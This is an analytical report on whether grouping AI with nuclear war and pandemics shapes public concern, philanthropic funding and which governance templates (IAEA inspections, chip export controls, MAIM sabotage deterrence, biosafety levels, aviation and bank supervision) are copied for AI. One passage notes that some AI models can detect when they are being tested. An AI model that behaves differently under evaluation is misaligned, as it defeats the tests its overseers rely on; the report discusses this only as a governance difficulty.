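People can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used a survey that made people choose between messages about AI. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle.

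The method measures only relative appeal, so a message about extinction could come last and still move some people. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public on AI, advise campaigners to talk about everyday harms instead. They also report a June 2025 survey in which about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, unemployment, mental health or climate change. So two years after the extinction statement, AI had not replaced war among the public's worries, though the survey can't show whether people would have worried more about war if they had not also been worried about AI.

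### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint about distraction into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation.
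- AI companies steer public debate toward future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this, because it attracted investors and also made more people worry. Executives were already powerful, and those in the tobacco and energy industries have usually played down risks. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

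Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but they allow for some distraction. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction, so a government that cares about both has to choose how much to spend on each. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, so the paper isn't neutral. Its examples also can't show how many more laws on present harms politicians would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

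Funding for work on present harms continued. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $0.57 million over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled.

Institutions face limits that survey participants don't, such as a summit's fixed number of sessions or a foundation's budget and small staff. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus suits an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on warming instead of local air pollution. That may be a good reason for the agenda, but it left one session for present harms, which covered democracy, human rights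 and fairness.

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public doesn't rank highly. A handful of foundation officers could therefore shift much of the funding for a danger even if public opinion stayed the same.

### Donors who fund AI safety

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these figures for its commitments:

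| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million in part of the year |

In two years, AI funding grew about sixfold and biosecurity funding at least fivefold. Biosecurity received 15 percent of the combined total in 2024 and 16 percent in 2025. Its share for 2026 is about 13 percent on these figures, but the true share is probably higher because the biosecurity figure leaves out the last months of the year. Coefficient Giving is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026.

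A donor with a large fortune can spend more on every cause at once, at least for a while. Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by staff time, not money. If AI is crowding out other work there, it is probably by taking up the time of grantmakers who could have done that work.

Crowding out is easier to see at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, because its budget is not growing in the same way. The fund allocated about $34 million in 2025 and planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. About $29 million of the 2025 money, or 86 percent, went to AI. Biosecurity got about $2.6 million and other global catastrophic risks less than $0.2 million. The split is approximate because some of the 89 recipients work on several risks.

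The fund's earlier rounds seem to have included more work on nuclear war, though nobody has sorted their grants as carefully. When the total is fixed, an extra dollar for AI has to come from something else, so a shift like this crowds out other work. It could still be the right decision if Tallinn's money does more good in AI.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, funds work on both AI and nuclear weapons. It directed more than $50 million in 2025 and entered 2026 with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons. At least in staff, that is a much more even split than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's.

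Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are entrepreneurs, looks for gaps that larger funders leave. One is unofficial diplomacy, in which current, former and likely future officials of rival powers meet privately. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that such programs involving the United States receive only $1 million to $4 million a year from all donors, and it considers them among the best opportunities for reducing catastrophic risk.

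### How much each danger gets

Funding comparisons between risks depend on what people count. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy is about 20 times as large as that for AI safety. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives a yearly figure for nuclear issues, and the biosecurity range below comes from Founders Pledge.

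| Purpose | Philanthropic money a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting climate change | $9 billion to $15 billion | 2023 |
| AI safety and security | roughly $450 million to $750 million | 2024 |
| Preventing catastrophic biological events | tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | recent |
| Nuclear security | about $47 million | years up to 2020 |

The AI range is the climate range divided by 20. It is already out of date, because Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 alone would exceed it.

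Coefficient Giving compared AI with climate change to argue that AI receives much less than "some other societal-scale risks". The extinction statement also uses the phrase "societal-scale risks", but its examples are pandemics and nuclear war. A comparison with nuclear war would have suggested the opposite, because donors gave AI safety at least nine times as much. Anyone raising money for one risk on a list can make it look neglected by comparing it with a well-funded one.

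Governments spend far more than foundations, though much of their nuclear spending pays for the weapons themselves. The nine nuclear-armed countries spent $118.8 billion on their arsenals in 2025, according to *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion* by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). ICAN thinks this makes the world more dangerous, while supporters of deterrence think the weapons help prevent war. Counting the money as spending on reducing nuclear risk therefore means siding with supporters of deterrence. Toma notes that private donors were expected to give $42 million a year after the MacArthur Foundation left the field, while the US government was spending $63.4 billion a year, and argues that private money is needed to pay for independent checks on governments.

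Public spending on pandemics is hard to separate from spending on ordinary health care, because the same laboratories and hospitals also deal with common illnesses. Some new projects also address two risks at once. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government put £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity in October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, not cash. An analyst could count the laboratory as spending on AI or on pandemics.

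### When the MacArthur Foundation left

The MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the nuclear field before the 2023 extinction statement, so its exit is not a clear case of AI crowding out other risks. Its last nuclear payments were due at the end of 2023, but foundations decide to leave a field long before they stop paying. Kalionzes and Schlater, who were senior officers in the nuclear program, date the decision to the end of 2020 in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. The foundation announced it in February 2021, according to its *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*. That was 21 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and 27 months before the extinction statement.

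The foundation's explanation doesn't involve AI. In 2015 it began concentrating on a few large programs called Big Bets, each with a time limit and a midpoint review. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, a review concluded that the nuclear program would not reach its ambitious goals in time. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that all four Big Bets, including the one on climate, were finished or due to finish within a few years.

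Staff changes may also have mattered. The lead nuclear officer left for another foundation around the time a new president took over, and by mid-2020 nobody in a senior position was arguing for the program. MacArthur gave $1 million over two years to an AI research institute in 2021, but that institute studies the present harms of AI, and the nuclear program had been spending about $15 million a year.

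Nuclear philanthropy was losing donors well before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The W. Alton Jones Foundation and the Ford Foundation withdrew in the 2000s, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance*. A question on a forecasting site, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists yearly totals that peak at $83.7 million in 2018 and fall to $27.2 million in 2021. The later totals may be incomplete, and a few long grants can make a single year look unusually high.

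The timing shows that the extinction statement did not cause MacArthur to leave nuclear funding, but donors who might have replaced it may still have chosen AI instead. The amount they would have had to replace is uncertain. Toma's figures put MacArthur's share of nuclear funding at about a third, while other estimates range from 45 to 54 percent. Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview planned to give around $10 million a year, but still predicted a severe and perhaps permanent loss of experts.

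### Nuclear money from AI donors

Some of the donors most worried about AI also support work on nuclear risk, which is evidence against the idea that AI is drawing money away from the nuclear field. Longview's plans already suggested this in 2022, and a joint fund begun in April 2025 is clearer evidence. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) describes a group that pledged up to $10.2 million. Carnegie, the largest private funder in the field, promised up to $4 million of that over two years, and Longview and Founders Pledge were among the other founders. Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, used the broader category to seek money for nuclear work, saying she hoped to attract donors "focused on reducing existential threats", among others.

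Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the funders of each of the first 12 projects, which received $5.44 million in total. Longview helped fund ten of them, and Founders Pledge helped fund an eleventh. None of the 12 project titles mentions AI, and only one mentions emerging technologies. These donors were apparently not just funding AI research under a nuclear heading, although Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons as a particular focus.

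The sums are small, however. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization that will research how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That grant is about as large as the total of the more than 600 nuclear grants Carnegie has made since 1983, before adjusting for inflation, and about 29 times the consortium's first round.

The consortium received nearly 500 applications, and Longview considers more than $68 million of the proposals promising. The first round covered about 8 percent of that amount. Nuclear projects seem to lack money, while Coefficient Giving lacks staff to assess AI projects. If so, an additional dollar could do more good in nuclear work, even if AI is the greater danger. But Longview is looking for nuclear donors, so it has a reason to judge proposals generously.

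### Biosecurity money from AI donors

AI donors have brought more money to biosecurity than to nuclear security. Coefficient Giving's growth is the largest example with a separate biosecurity figure. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made engineered pandemics one of four areas in its program on AI's risks, along with cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was completing more than $130 million in grants across the program, but does not give biosecurity's share.

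Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wants to prioritize defenses that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and earlier detection of outbreaks. These would help against both natural and engineered pandemics. Other grants are more closely tied to AI. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to researchers at the University of Virginia to study how well AI models' test scores reflect what the models can do in real biology labs, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. That project is useful for judging AI, but it would do little to stop another pandemic like Covid.

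So far, there is more evidence that AI has drawn money into biosecurity than that it has taken money out. The benefit may go mainly to work that AI donors see as part of their own cause. These donors might be less interested in monitoring bird flu on farms than in testing whether chatbots are dangerous.

### Other reasons for AI's growing share

Even where AI has taken money or attention from another risk, grouping the two together may not be the cause. Coefficient Giving attributes its urgency about AI to the technology's rapid improvement, the spread of AI agents that write software, the fast-growing revenue of AI companies and its staff's experience using AI. Many experts now expect very powerful AI sooner than they used to. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments more than doubled in 2025 and may nearly triple in 2026, two and three years after the extinction statement. That timing fits progress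 in AI better than it fits the statement, although the statement may have helped prepare donors for the idea that AI is a serious risk.

Some donors had also reached their own views long before 2023. Tallinn helped found the Cambridge centre in 2012, and Coefficient Giving had worked on AI for almost a decade by 2025. Anyone who accepted odds like Ord's would probably have favored AI whether or not it appeared on a list beside nuclear war. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 86 percent for AI is far from the even split that partition dependence would encourage.

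Another explanation is that AI has created new fortunes. The OpenAI Foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion over a year across its programs, and Coefficient Giving is preparing for the many new donors who may appear. Most of the Foundation's money exists only because investors value OpenAI so highly, so hardly any of it can have come from budgets for reducing nuclear risk.

A better test would compare foundations that opened AI programs with similar ones that did not, to see whether the first group cut its nuclear and biosecurity grants more. The grant data would have to start well before 2023, or researchers would mistake decisions such as MacArthur's for a response to AI.

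They would also need to track where people work. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries to compete for talent, and it says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. A young physicist who might once have joined an arms control group could take a better-paid job in AI safety instead. The nuclear field would then lose an expert without any donor cutting a grant.

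## Whether the grouping decides which rules are copied

Governments making rules for AI usually start from rules they already have. Officials who think of AI as something like nuclear war may copy nuclear inspections, controls on uranium or Cold War deterrence. Officials who think of it as something like a pandemic may copy safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. People have adapted all of these for AI, and each rests on assumptions about the danger it originally addressed.

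Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one. People use it to argue for opposing policies. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race for advanced AI. Others want to restrain countries with something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

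### An inspection agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors count and measure it. The method works because uranium and plutonium are physical, fairly scarce and recognizable, and because governments control most of them.

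*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, many of which discuss the IAEA as a model. An AI agency could take on some of the IAEA's work fairly easily, such as setting safety standards, carrying out technical research and helping countries cooperate, because these tasks don't require it to count anything.

Inspection is harder to copy because software is easy to hide and changes quickly, and private companies do most of the development. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its rules. Governments built the nuclear system after Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger, but they still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Makrehchi (2025) adds in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads so cheaply.

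A 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that both sides could trust a physical measurement like this one. Nobody has a comparable test that inspectors could use to tell whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are studying what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

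Baker, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He thinks the problem could be manageable if inspectors focus on things they can verify, above all computer chips. They might then be able to count a data center's chips and perhaps tell how heavily its owner has used them. That would be enough to enforce a limit on computing, but it would not show whether the model trained there was safe. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because the material they check is itself what a bomb maker needs.

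Many scholars therefore recommend borrowing different features from several institutions. For example, governments might model their scientific reports on the climate panel's and their technical standards on those of the international body for civil aviation.

### Chips in place of uranium

Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling uranium and plutonium. Supporters of similar controls for AI focus on advanced chips, because training the most capable models takes very many of them and only a few companies can make them.

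The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 to slow China's military modernization. A year later, President Biden's executive order on AI set requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended the export controls to the trained models themselves and limited how many chips most countries could buy.

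Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that these rules mistakenly treat computing power as a measure of danger. Biden's order justified its threshold by the risk that AI would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But it covered models based on the computing power used to build them, whether or not they could do any of those things.

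Such a threshold misses small, specialized systems. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on hardware about 14 times less powerful than a leading chip. They also cite a Chinese image dataset for training software to recognize equipment on American and allied warships. Chinese companies have also trained leading language models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that the export rules allowed.

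Better training methods also make a fixed computing threshold less effective. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing to produce a model with the same abilities. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years from now, far below the threshold, and would be just as dangerous. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes much less.

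Hatz describes two more differences. Chips are not radioactive, so smugglers can hide them more easily. And a company that publishes a trained model still has it, unlike a country that gives away a bomb, and other people can copy the model without buying the chips that trained it.

Gupta and Reddie also think the threshold made the policy unstable. The Commerce Department published the rules in January 2025. Within four months, by then under President Trump, it announced that it would withdraw them, mainly because of the burden on industry and the harm to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of powerful chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Officials had never defined the "weaponization" they wanted to prevent, so nobody had to show that the sales were safe.

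Their proposed definition may be too broad to fix this. It covers any AI system that someone uses, or could immediately use, to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict. Many ordinary systems could be used in one of those ways. Their other suggestion, to test regularly what systems can do and adjust the thresholds to match, is more practical. The tests would consider data and algorithms as well as computing.

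A computing threshold is easier to defend as a way to choose which models to test, because a government can't test every model and the ones that took the most computing are likely to have the widest range of abilities. Similarly, a tax office can audit the largest companies first without believing that they cheat more. This reasoning works only for general-purpose models, so small military systems, which are already in use, would need a separate rule.

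Officials chose to control chips partly for reasons other than the chips' resemblance to uranium. Gupta and Reddie note that export agencies were already used to writing numerical limits, licensing shipments and checking physical goods. The agencies might have applied these methods to chips even if nobody had compared AI with nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the clearest case of a template that follows from the grouping. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. He and his coauthors reject comparisons of AI with electricity or the printing press because they hide the danger to national security. They instead compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and take most of their policies from that comparison.

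Their best-known proposal is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), which they adapted from mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no country tries to dominate the world with a superintelligent AI because its rivals, fearing that the country might lose control of the AI or use it against them, would sabotage the project first.

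The sabotage would escalate in steps. A government would first spy on the project and might then secretly corrupt its training. Open cyberattacks on a data center or its power supply would follow, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They think MAIM accurately describes the present situation, because data centers are hard to protect and burying them would add years and enormous costs.

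"Superintelligence Strategy" takes several safeguards from the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against missiles, so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first. Governments could similarly agree not to fortify data centers. They could also build data centers far from cities, as they did with missile silos, and allow inspections so that rivals would not attack one that only runs a chatbot.

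MAIM usefully describes how governments might behave. A government that believes a rival is about to gain permanent control over it may well attack, and people who want one country to win an AI race need to consider that. Hendrycks and colleagues use this point to argue against the proposed Manhattan Project for AI, which China could watch by satellite and would have strong reason to disrupt.

The analogy is much weaker as a plan for stability. Under MAD, a government retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake, whereas under MAIM it has to act before the danger arrives, based on a guess about what a rival's software will be able to do. If countries carried out 20 very large training runs a year and intelligence agencies mistook 1 in 50 for a bid for dominance, somebody would sabotage a harmless project about every two and a half years. Nuclear deterrence has also had false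 alarms, but ordinary business activity doesn't set them off.

The incentives also differ. A nuclear attacker expects to suffer terribly, while a country that secretly damages a rival's AI project may gain from it, even if the project was harmless. Governments might therefore sabotage each other routinely. Hendrycks and colleagues partly recognize this problem, since they want countries to agree in advance on which projects count as destabilizing. But AI companies use the same data centers for ordinary products and for research on better models, and nobody has a simple test to tell the two apart.

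### Laboratory levels and the CBRN list

Some AI companies have borrowed from biosafety rules instead. Laboratories that handle germs work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a similar scale, called AI Safety Levels, and promised stronger safeguards as its models became more capable.

Matching precautions to the danger suits AI well, since a company doesn't need to guard a weak model like a strong one. Anthropic's third level also included protection against theft, which resembles keeping a virus inside a laboratory. But unlike a laboratory, an AI company wants millions of customers to use its product, so Anthropic also needed safeguards against misuse by customers, which the biosafety levels do not cover. Biologists also usually know roughly what a germ does before they assign it a level, whereas developers often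 discover a model's abilities only after training it.

A better biological precedent for controlling AI misuse is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Some companies that make DNA check whether a customer has asked for part of a known pathogen and refuse suspicious orders. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to detect and block dangerous requests in a similar way. That can work when customers use a model on the company's computers, because the company sees every request. It fails for models that people can download, because the company can't see or block those requests.

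The weapons category has more directly influenced which dangers companies and governments look for. Companies have promised to reduce risks from every kind of CBRN weapon and from explosives. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

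California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same category. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An incident of that size is far smaller than the catastrophes in the 2022 tournament, so a "catastrophic risk" that a company reports under SB 53 could be very different from a nuclear war.

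Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, think companies focus too much on one member of the category. They trace some of the government's concern to a 2023 White House visit by Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector. He brought test tubes and said that their contents could cause a deadly pandemic if properly assembled, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Companies and officials have since concentrated on the threat of a lone terrorist making a virus with AI's help.

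This leaves out terrorist groups and states, as well as chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. Hersman and Nelson report that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but say nothing about chemical or explosive attacks. Making a chemical weapon takes different steps from making a virus, so a model that passes one test might fail the other. Companies can therefore promise to guard against everything on the CBRN list while testing for only part of it.

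Concentrating on pandemics can still be reasonable, because a pandemic could kill far more people. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that AI will help cause a pandemic that kills 10 million, and a 5 percent chance that it will help with a chemical attack that kills 200. The expected deaths are:

pandemic: 0.1% × 10 million = 10,000

chemical attack: 5% × 200 = 10

A company with money for only one kind of test should then choose pandemic testing. But if a company already does a lot of pandemic testing, one more test might remove only 0.001 percent of that risk, preventing 0.1 expected deaths. If its first serious chemical test removed 10 percent of the smaller chemical risk, it would prevent one expected death.

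Hersman and Nelson also argue that someone who asks an AI about a chemical attack today may be preparing for a biological one tomorrow, so AI companies that ignore the smaller danger could miss a warning of the larger one. They want governments, which have secret intelligence on weapons programs, to work with companies, which know what their models can do and what suspicious users ask for.

### What nuclear history is useful for

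Most critics of the nuclear comparison say AI and nuclear technology are too different for one to be a model for the other. Hatz accepts the differences but thinks critics overlook most of the comparison's uses. In the 43 works, scholars also used nuclear history in three ways that do not require the technologies to be very similar.

Nuclear strategists' ideas about deterrence, arms races and stability can make arguments about AI more exact. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined a theory of arms races with a theory of patent races. They found that safety work could sometimes increase the danger, because companies or countries that felt safer would release less mature systems sooner. They also found that closely matched competitors were especially dangerous.

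Scholars also draw warnings from nuclear history. The clearest is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and carried out all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it.

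By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded in 1968, after both superpowers had become able to destroy each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see a plan for AI as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Their warning is about how governments respond to an offer that would leave them permanently weaker, so it holds despite the differences between uranium and software.

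Soviet spies learned a great deal about the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because their ideas would leak and competitors would be close behind. Learning that a template would fail is also useful. If scholars find that an IAEA for AI could not do its main job, governments can avoid spending years building one.

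Nuclear history makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, officials seriously considered plans that would have seemed naive at almost any other time. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control. Some scholars have revived similar ideas for AI. One proposal, NPT+, would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI in return for following rules on its use and sharing the benefits.

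This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but it has limits. Hatz included only works that draw lessons for AI from a close look at nuclear history or theory. The review therefore shows what careful scholars can learn from the comparison, but not whether they would have learned more from another technology, or how the comparison affects a senator who has heard only the words "Manhattan Project". Historians also have only one nuclear age to study. The Baruch Plan failed partly because of growing hostility between the superpowers, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, so fairness may not have been enough to save it.

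Gibbons uses the comparison much as Hatz recommends, likening the president's sole power to order a nuclear strike to an AI company head's power to release a new model. Gibbons thinks it is dangerous to give one person so much responsibility in either case. But a nuclear strike kills people within minutes, while a released model does harm later, when people misuse it. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to approve the first use of nuclear weapons. Requiring a second person to approve a model's release would help only if somebody could predict what users would do with the model.

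The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that people usually choose historical comparisons with a comforting end. Governments managed the nuclear arms race, so comparing AI to it suggests that they will manage AI too. The same history includes several near disasters, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Anyone who cites arms control as a success ought to mention that it needed constant renewal.

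### Rules from outside the list

The EU's AI Act, the largest of the main AI laws, draws on product safety law, Hatz notes. If the grouping decided which rules governments copied, the Act would resemble arms control or disease control instead. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement. The Act sorts many AI systems by what people use them for. A system that screens job applicants or controls a medical device has to meet strict requirements, while most others face few or none.

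Product safety rules work well for AI with a specific use, because regulators can check whether it does its job safely. They work poorly for general-purpose models, because one model may write poems, advise patients and search for weaknesses in a computer network. European lawmakers therefore added separate rules for such models after ChatGPT appeared. Under those rules, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the code of practice that explains them names CBRN weapons. The older part of the law copies the rules for products such as machinery, while the newer part resembles the controls that Gupta and Reddie criticize.

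SB 53 combines two sources in a similar way. The dangers it names come partly from the weapons category, but like investor protection laws, it mainly requires companies to disclose information. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Anthropic supported SB 53 because it thought in 2025 that the risks were too unclear for detailed rules, and that disclosure would provide the evidence to write better ones later. In both places, the category seems to have affected which dangers lawmakers named more than what kind of rule they wrote.

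People who signed the extinction statement have also chosen different templates. Sam Altman proposed an agency like the IAEA, Hendrycks adapted nuclear deterrence, and Amodei looked to ordinary regulation. In the June essay, Amodei wrote that the best comparison for now is with cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or used badly. Anthropic proposed that the government, or private testers it authorizes, check the most advanced models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration checks aircraft.

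The purpose of the rule explains these choices better than the grouping does. Altman and Hendrycks were thinking mainly about how countries could restrain one another, and Amodei about how a government could make companies behave safely. The works in Hatz's review divide in roughly the same way. Those on international agreements often draw on the IAEA and arms control, while those on safety within a country draw on nuclear power stations, aviation, medicines and finance. Even "nuclear" rules need not be rules for weapons, since a nuclear power station is an industrial product with a safety regulator.

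The extinction statement lists pandemics before nuclear war, yet no public health institution has become as popular a model for AI as the IAEA. If being on the list were enough to make a risk's institutions a model, people would presumably propose a World Health Organization for AI about as often as an IAEA for AI. Rivalry between the United States and China probably makes the Cold War come to mind more easily.

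Some evidence suggests that the grouping does affect which rules are copied. Fujimoto and Benz chose nuclear arms control as their main model for military AI partly because they consider both dangers existential. They also let nuclear policy stand in for chemical, biological and radiological policy "for simplicity", as the WMD category encourages people to do. Amodei wrote in June that AI might soon look less like airplanes and more like nuclear material that people could turn into weapons, and that governments might then need stronger measures. People who expect extinction thus seem more willing to copy rules for weapons, even if the grouping alone does not decide which rules they copy.

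Which field's rules are copied sometimes makes little practical difference. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at no more than three in a million, and Hendrycks and colleagues want about the same limit on the risk of losing control of AI. The limit Price takes from commercial aviation is 30 times stricter, but the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is more than 1,000 times Compton's limit, so AI would exceed both limits.

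### Amodei's proposals and their models

Amodei's later essays allow a more detailed test. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, following the example of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. The table combines them with the export controls Amodei also wants, using details from *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

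| Proposal | Closest existing model | Is the model a weapons rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Safety reporting in aviation and nuclear power | No |
| Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block dangerous ones | FAA approval of aircraft | No |
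| Evaluators work inside companies with nearly the same access as employees | Bank supervision | No |
| Companies wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones | None that is close | No |
| The law limits how fast AI improves across the industry | Arms control, loosely | Partly |
| The United States blocks exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China | Controls on nuclear material and military technology | Yes |

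Amodei named aircraft regulation and bank supervision as models, and the other matches between proposed and existing rules are approximate. Most of the rules for domestic companies come from ordinary industries, while the one aimed at a rival country resembles a weapons rule.

The FAA model fits AI in that the government checks a product before the public uses it and can withdraw approval later. But aviation regulators learned what to test for from decades of accidents, and some AI models, unlike airplanes, can detect when they are being tested. The government also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

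One good reason to copy bank supervision is that evaluators who stay inside a company could see more than occasional testers, including how it trains its models. But supervisors worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it, so access is not enough. The evaluators would also need expertise, independence and someone in government willing to act on their reports.

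The waiting period has no close model because it addresses a problem that other industries don't have. AI companies already use their models to help develop new ones, and Amodei wants to prevent AI from improving itself without any people involved. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. Parekh illustrated the newsletter with an animation of Amodei lowering control rods, which slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The image fits the rule quite well, although the proposal doesn't come from nuclear regulation.

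The hardest part of Amodei's plan is China. He wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while denying it advanced chips, remote access to data centers and the secrets of American models. He argues that democracies can slow down only if they keep their lead. Judging by the Baruch Plan, Beijing could see this as an American offer to cooperate on terms that keep China behind. In this case, knowing the nuclear history might help officials avoid a mistake they could easily make if they relied on rules from aviation or banking.

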